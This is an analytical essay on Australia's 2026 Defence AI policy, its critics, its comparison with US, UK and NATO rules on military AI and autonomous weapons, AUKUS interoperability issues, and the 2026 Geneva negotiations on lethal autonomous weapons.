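Defence released its own public rules on AI on 19 March 2026, five years after MEAID, as Cyber Daily reported in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The government's first policy on AI in the public service had left room for such rules by excluding Defence and the intelligence agencies, as Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The new document carries a 2025 copyright notice, and its lists of related documents include nothing later than 2024, so Defence may have finished much of the text well before releasing it.

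The Australian Department of Defence set three requirements: use of AI must be lawful, follow five values-based principles and have controls proportionate to the risk. The principles are:

- **Accountable:** an identifiable Defence official answers for every outcome.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** the design allows people to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate.
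- **Explainable:** people can trace how the system's inputs relate to its outputs.
- **Human-centric:** Defence considers the effects on people at every level.
- **Reliable and secure:** the system performs dependably in well-defined uses, and there are provisions in case it fails.

The word "unintended" is necessary in a military policy because many of these systems are meant to do harm, and the requirement of lawfulness has to limit that intended harm.

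The most practical new element is the Accountable Officer, the official who answers for an AI capability at its current stage. The role changes hands when, for example, the capability moves from acquisition into service. The outgoing officer must document the system's risks, limits and controls, as well as the transfer itself. Officials remain accountable for their own earlier decisions, and nobody can hand accountability to a machine. This is a reasonable defence against the moral crumple zone, since the operator is no longer the only person on record as responsible.

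Accountable Officers must also ensure that each system has a suitable "control model", an arrangement between the user and the machine. A person might approve each action, or supervise and intervene when necessary. People and machines might also work as a team, or machines might work with other machines. Defence therefore avoids a single rule that would make a close-in gun useless. But the policy leaves this important choice to one official and gives no criteria for making it.

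The 2026 policy covers frontier models and applies to both warfighting and support functions. It binds the Department of Defence, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, applies its own 2023 framework, *Ethical AI in the ASD*. No such framework for intelligence was public when Devitt and Copeland wrote, although the government had already agreed that there should be one. The policy has no instructions for cases that involve both Defence and the directorate, such as an ADF targeting tool that uses the directorate's intelligence.

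### Facets and adopted principles

The adopted principles are similar enough to MEAID's facets that the two could be confused. In the table below, the middle column is from Annex B and the right-hand column gives the closest match in the 2026 policy.

| MEAID facet | Civilian principles in Annex B | Closest part of the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Wellbeing; human-centred values | Accountable principle; Accountable Officers; human-centric principle |
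| Governance | Accountability; transparency and explainability; contestability | Control models; proportionate controls |
| Trust | Reliability and safety; fairness; privacy and security | Reliable and secure principle; bias and harm mitigation |
| Law | None | Lawfulness requirement |
| Traceability | None, though implied | Explainable principle; documented transfers between officers |

Every facet of the method has a counterpart in the policy, and law is now a binding requirement, so Defence has closed the worst gap in Annex B. The policy describes its principles as aligned with the civilian ones, but it drops contestability. A sailor passed over by an algorithm has no process under the policy for challenging the result. The sailor could presumably still use ordinary military complaint procedures, but only after learning that an algorithm was involved.

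The policy's list of related documents includes the directorate's framework, the civilian principles and Defence's data strategy, but not MEAID. An officer who reads the policy and wants a method for meeting it will therefore find no reference to the one that Defence's own scientists helped write. The omission doesn't prove that Defence rejected MEAID, because the list may leave out reports that were never official. It is also unclear from the similarities between the two documents whether MEAID influenced the policy, since other countries' principles cover much of the same ground.

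### Did the chapter get what it asked for?

Devitt and Copeland wanted a policy that defined Defence's legal and ethical requirements. The 2026 document largely does so in broad terms, but it is less clear about software that helps commanders choose targets. Personnel must consider the law for every use of AI, but the instruction to seek early advice on an Article 36 review covers "AI in a weapon system". A targeting tool that runs on an ordinary computer could fall outside that instruction.

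Devitt and Copeland also wanted the policy to draw on the knowledge of defence companies. Defence may have consulted these companies, but the policy contains no sign of it. Its stated influences are the government's policy for civilian agencies and the government's ethics framework.

Their call for a practical method within the acquisition process has had the least success. Accountable Officers must document risks and controls, and Defence must test its systems, but the policy has no equivalent of the matrix or the LEAPP. For example, the Accountable Officer for the promotion algorithm must monitor, address and report on bias, but has no published form, threshold or test to use. By contrast, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) has given civilian agencies an impact assessment tool. The last of the new requirements for those agencies is due to take effect in December 2026.

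The policy also doesn't fully address the problem that led Devitt and Copeland to focus on procurement. It covers AI that companies develop for Defence, but it assigns duties to Defence personnel, so Defence must still write those duties into contracts. Companies can learn Defence's values from the policy, but very little about what evidence to provide. Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommended in February 2026 that states publish clear expectations for companies that supply military AI.

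### The critics

The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) reached a similar verdict within days. It welcomed the policy's broad scope and commitment to legal reviews, but found it "thin on implementation, compliance, monitoring, resourcing, or reporting". It found little on how the Army, Navy and Air Force would carry out the policy, and no detail on testing systems that may behave unpredictably in combat. The praise for legal reviews is a little generous, since Article 36 already bound Australia. The criticism is fair, although detailed instructions often follow a short policy. By making the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre the hub for governing AI, the policy partly addresses an earlier complaint about unclear responsibility from the University of Queensland's Law and the Future of War group.

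A commander could need the missing detail within seconds. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI, with a reported confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise the strike. The officer asks the legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, and published doctrine doesn't settle this. The author calls the March policy the right one but wants it supplemented by an operational standard that includes a second person's approval for some AI-recommended strikes and a new legal review when someone updates the model.

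The scene also shows a problem with Accountable Officers. The policy gives posts such as capability manager and design authority as examples of the role. If the AI belongs to an ally, there may be no Australian in any such post, which would leave the officer in the chair as the only obvious candidate.

*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), published in June on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, makes a broader attack. It starts by noting that Australia plans to invest roughly A$425 billion in military capability by 2035–36, with AI in almost every part of it. The author fears that faster alerts could push leaders towards escalation in a crisis before they understand what is happening. The article proposes requiring the system to wait for human review at certain points, auditing important decisions made with AI, and stating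 publicly which decisions Australia will never automate.

The article never mentions the March policy, so its claim that nobody governs AI across the defence budget is overstated. It also attributes the duty of informed human judgement in targeting to Article 36, which concerns the review of weapons. But these errors don't undermine its proposals. Defence's policy includes traceability and reviews after incidents, which would help an auditor, but it has no mandatory pauses and no list of decisions reserved for people.

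*Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, published in The Strategist in May 2026, argued from the opposite direction that the rules were already too strict for electronic warfare. The author's company works on jammers that learn from each signal they detect and may have to respond to one that nobody has seen before. The article contends that nobody can trace how such a system turns inputs into outputs, and that officials who are personally accountable for results will avoid buying it. The author would instead judge officials on the quality of their testing and supervision.

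The strength of this objection depends on what "traceable" means, which the policy doesn't define. Few modern systems would pass if officials had to explain every calculation inside a model, but a learning jammer could comply if they needed a record of which signal arrived, which version of the software was running and how the jammer responded. Both camps of critics would therefore benefit from a published guide to what counts as enough evidence for each kind of system.

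Defence does not appear to have published one, or to have answered its critics directly. In April 2026 the Australian Department of Defence listed the policy as the only resource on its AI web page. The nearest thing to a reply is an August podcast with its chief data officer and an AI strategist. According to Defence Connect's summary, commanders make the final decisions, and AI presents options that they can trace to the source data. Experimental systems run on ranges with physical limiters, while office systems stay in closed test environments until Defence has vetted them. These precautions are sensible, but a supplier could not use them as design requirements.

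Researchers are producing the more detailed work. The Australian Army Research Centre's 2026 special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes an article by Copeland on legal reviews over the life of a military AI system and one by Goussac and Boulanin on responsible procurement in Australia. Like MEAID in 2021, these articles can inform Defence's rules but are not binding.

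## How Australia compares with its allies

In the scene from The Cove, an Australian officer with a strike recommendation from an ally's AI needs to know how far the two countries' rules agree. Devitt and Copeland expected close agreement. They wrote soon after Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. The defence partnership is best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, but the three leaders also named AI among the first technologies they would work on together. Devitt and Copeland thought the partnership would probably lead the three countries to share more data and AI, and to govern them in similar ways.

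Australia could also build on Five Eyes, its intelligence-sharing partnership with the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, and on the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led forum it helped found. Devitt and Copeland listed 16 members of the forum, including every Five Eyes country except New Zealand. They predicted that Australia would probably stay aligned with its allies' AI frameworks, particularly those of the UK and the US.

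That was a fairly safe prediction, because they didn't say how large a difference would count against it. To support it, they cite a British roadmap for AI in general and a report by a US advisory commission, neither of which sets rules for an armed force. Annex B likewise compares MEAID only with civilian principles, although the US had adopted military ones in February 2020.

Zoe Stanley-Lockman's 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared military approaches, sorting US allies by whether their views on ethical military AI were articulated, emerging or nascent. Devitt and Copeland quote her description of MEAID as "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies". She liked that Defence could use MEAID's tools to check whether contractors had acted on the risks they identified before a purchase went further.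 MEAID had no official force in 2021, but it was more detailed than the official US principles, which were one sentence each.

### Principles and weapons rules

Australia now has official principles too, and the table compares them with those of its allies. The table includes NATO because many of Australia's partners are members, though Australia is not.

| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
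|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | Accountable; bias and harm mitigation; explainable; human-centric; reliable and secure (2026) | Responsible; equitable; traceable; reliable; governable (2020) | Human-centricity; responsibility; understanding; bias and harm mitigation; reliability (2022) | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation (2021) |
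| Whether they bind | Yes, as Defence policy | Yes, as department policy | Yes, through a 2024 directive | A political commitment by members |
| Duty to review weapons | Article 36 | The department's own policy | Article 36 | Depends on each member's treaties |
| Approval of autonomous weapons | No special procedure in the public policy | Senior officials approve many systems twice (2023) | A general requirement for human involvement (2022) | Left to members |

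The Australian principles match the British ones almost one for one, and both sets include one called "bias and harm mitigation". Devitt and Copeland's prediction has therefore come true for principles, at least in the UK's case. Defence did not necessarily copy its ally, since its policy credits the Australian government's civilian framework.

The US and NATO also require AI to be governable, meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Australia covers part of this with its control models and its provisions for failure. But a weapon can do something its commander never wanted without technically failing, so an explicit principle of governability would be useful.

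None of these principles is a statute, so their effect depends on how each government enforces them. The UK has probably done the most in written policy. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence used a directive on "dependable" AI, JSP 936, to turn the principles into requirements for project teams and to make each part of the ministry appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. MEAID's tools could have served a similar purpose in Australia if Defence had adopted them.

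The US is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it. The Pentagon has still required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. It can change that policy itself, whereas Australia would have to leave the treaty to end its duty to review weapons.

The US has the most definite rule for approving autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, after Devitt and Copeland had finished writing. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship from missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an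 urgent military need. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though people sometimes mistake it for a ban or a rule that someone must approve each shot.

The British rule is looser. The UK considers a weapon unacceptable if it identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by setting limits in advance, so in practice the rule is close to Australia's system of control.

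The armed aircraft in the earlier example would probably need both sets of American signatures. In Australia it would need a legal review and an Accountable Officer, but the public policy doesn't require anyone more senior to make the decision. Australia could adopt a version of the American procedure with little extra work, since it buys few weapons of this kind. The procedure would make clear who had accepted a weapon's error rate, though it wouldn't settle what rate is acceptable.

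American policy has also changed in a way that Devitt and Copeland did not foresee. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy telling officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits. Devitt and Copeland wanted developers to build ethical requirements into their products before selling them. A company that sells to both countries may now find that the United States, its largest customer, wants as few built-in limits as possible.

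### Building weapons together

The AUKUS partners have already encountered these differences in practice. In April 2023, their drones and ground vehicles worked together to find and track military targets in a trial at Upavon in southern England. According to the British government, the teams retrained AI models in flight and passed models from one country to another. The trial involved no attacks, but in a weapon, each of those steps could raise the question of whether it needs another legal review. If American engineers retrain a model that an Australian aircraft then uses, Australia still has to determine whether the new version is lawful, and for that it needs test results that the US may consider secret.

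The partners also have different treaty obligations. Australia and the UK have joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the US has joined neither. An autonomous launcher designed to scatter either weapon could pass an American review, but Australia could not lawfully use it for that purpose.

Allies can differ even on how a machine should treat doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Until 2023 the Pentagon denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. That July it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, which brought the US much closer to its partners. Engineers still have to convert "doubt" into a number. Suppose one country lets the software attack when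 its confidence is above 80 per cent, and another sets the limit at 95. A test at the higher setting would show very little about how many civilians the weapon would attack at the lower one, so the partners would need to test both.

The AUKUS partners could build every system to the strictest partner's rules, or give each country its own settings. The first option is simpler and makes it easier to exchange equipment in a war, but the other partners would have to accept limits that their own law doesn't impose. Separate settings avoid that problem but require more testing. They also create a risk that a unit borrowing an ally's aircraft will use it with the ally's settings. AUKUS needs agreed test records and a rule about who reviews updates more urgently than another list of shared principles.

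### Whether autonomous weapons need a treaty

The allies agree much less about new international law. Australia has said since 2017 that a sweeping ban on AWS would be premature. In 2019 it argued that a specific ban was unnecessary "at this time", provided states follow the law they have already accepted. The condition and the words "at this time" would allow Australia to change its position.

In 2015 a Senate committee had already gone further, saying that AWS might need a distinct arms control regime in future and recommending that the government support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime for them. Devitt and Copeland quote the recommendation but don't explain how it fits with the government's position. The two are partly compatible, because a regime can regulate weapons without banning them, but a government that thinks existing law is enough has little reason to push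 for a new regime.

In March 2022 Australia joined Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US in proposing a set of *Principles and Good Practices* to the UN Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. It restated how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and listed practices such as legal reviews, training and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, but would not have created any new obligations. A year later the same six countries and Poland proposed draft articles that looked more like a treaty. They included prohibitions, for example on autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, though the law already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon.

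New Zealand wants new obligations that would ban some systems and regulate the rest. It called for a "binding regulatory framework" at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening session. The next day, according to a second transcript with the same title, it argued that a binding instrument would set common standards and strengthen compliance with IHL. Its point about common standards is strong, because Sanders's main complaint about Australia's system of control was that it doesn't specify the standard a machine must meet.

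At the same meeting, Singapore made the best argument for waiting. It accepted that many people would regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. This is a real difficulty, especially with Russia. Yet Australia has not always waited for the major powers. Australia (2025) reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the harm from anti-personnel mines and upholding the convention that bans them, which China, Russia and the US have never joined. A defender of Australia's position could reply that landmines and their effects on civilians were well known before states banned them, while states had no agreed description of an AWS until September 2026.

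Campaigners object that Australia does not acknowledge the humanitarian risks of autonomous weapons. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* that the government seemed unwilling to place any limits on these weapons. The article shows the first Ghost Shark, an autonomous underwater vehicle that the American company Anduril makes for the Australian navy. The vehicle came off the production line in October 2025.

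"Unregulated" is too strong, because IHL already bound Australia when Byrne wrote, and Defence published its AI policy the following month. But a commitment to use weapons lawfully doesn't address the objection that a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill, even when the killing is lawful. Australia's reply is the system of control, under which people make the important decisions earlier. Whether this is good enough depends on whether a decision about a type of target, made hours before an attack, can count as a decision about the person who dies in it. Australia has said little about that question, which more legal checks won't settle.

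### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the GGE adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. This gave states more to work from at the conference than they had in 2021. The elements describe what a lethal AWS is, require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and include measures on risk and accountability. The GGE's mandate had left open whether the instrument would be binding.

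States made major concessions to reach consensus. Brazil complained that the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the language on prohibitions was weaker. Austria blamed a few delegations for making fundamental changes at the last minute. Australia's own AI policy requires reliability and includes traceability in its explainable principle, so on these points Defence now holds itself to a stricter standard than the one states could agree on.

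The text also left out when and how states should review a modified weapon, a subject on which Australia has unusual experience. The US said the group had needed more time to discuss it, and France named the same gap. Australia's armed forces already have an order to review modified weapons. The US also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law, much as officials have done at Australia's expert meetings.

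In September 2025, 42 states said that an earlier draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, more than 70 backed such work, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. At the September preparatory meeting, however, Australia's two AUKUS partners asked only for a new mandate that built on the GGE's results, and neither called for a binding treaty.

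Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the November conference weakened, step by step, a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

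States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty and blames the US as well as Russia. The evidence against Russia is stronger, because the account of the last few hours includes the specific words Russia refused. The evidence against the US is a more general claim that it gradually weakened the text during the week, as it had in September.

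Australia's position at the conference is unclear. It did not speak in the general exchange of views that opened the September meeting, and in November delegates did much of the bargaining in private. Its statements from the year before are favourable to the process but don't commit Australia to a treaty. In May 2025 the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) spoke for 21 countries, including the UK but not the US or New Zealand, and called the GGE's progress promising. Later that year Australia told the CCW's members that the convention was "equipped to address new weapons technologies". But Australia made both statements before anyone had proposed the 2028 deadline to the conference, so they don't show whether it supported the deadline.

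The consensus shows only that Australia did not block the final wording. That wording could lead to the binding rules New Zealand wants, or to something much like the voluntary practices Australia and its allies proposed in 2022.
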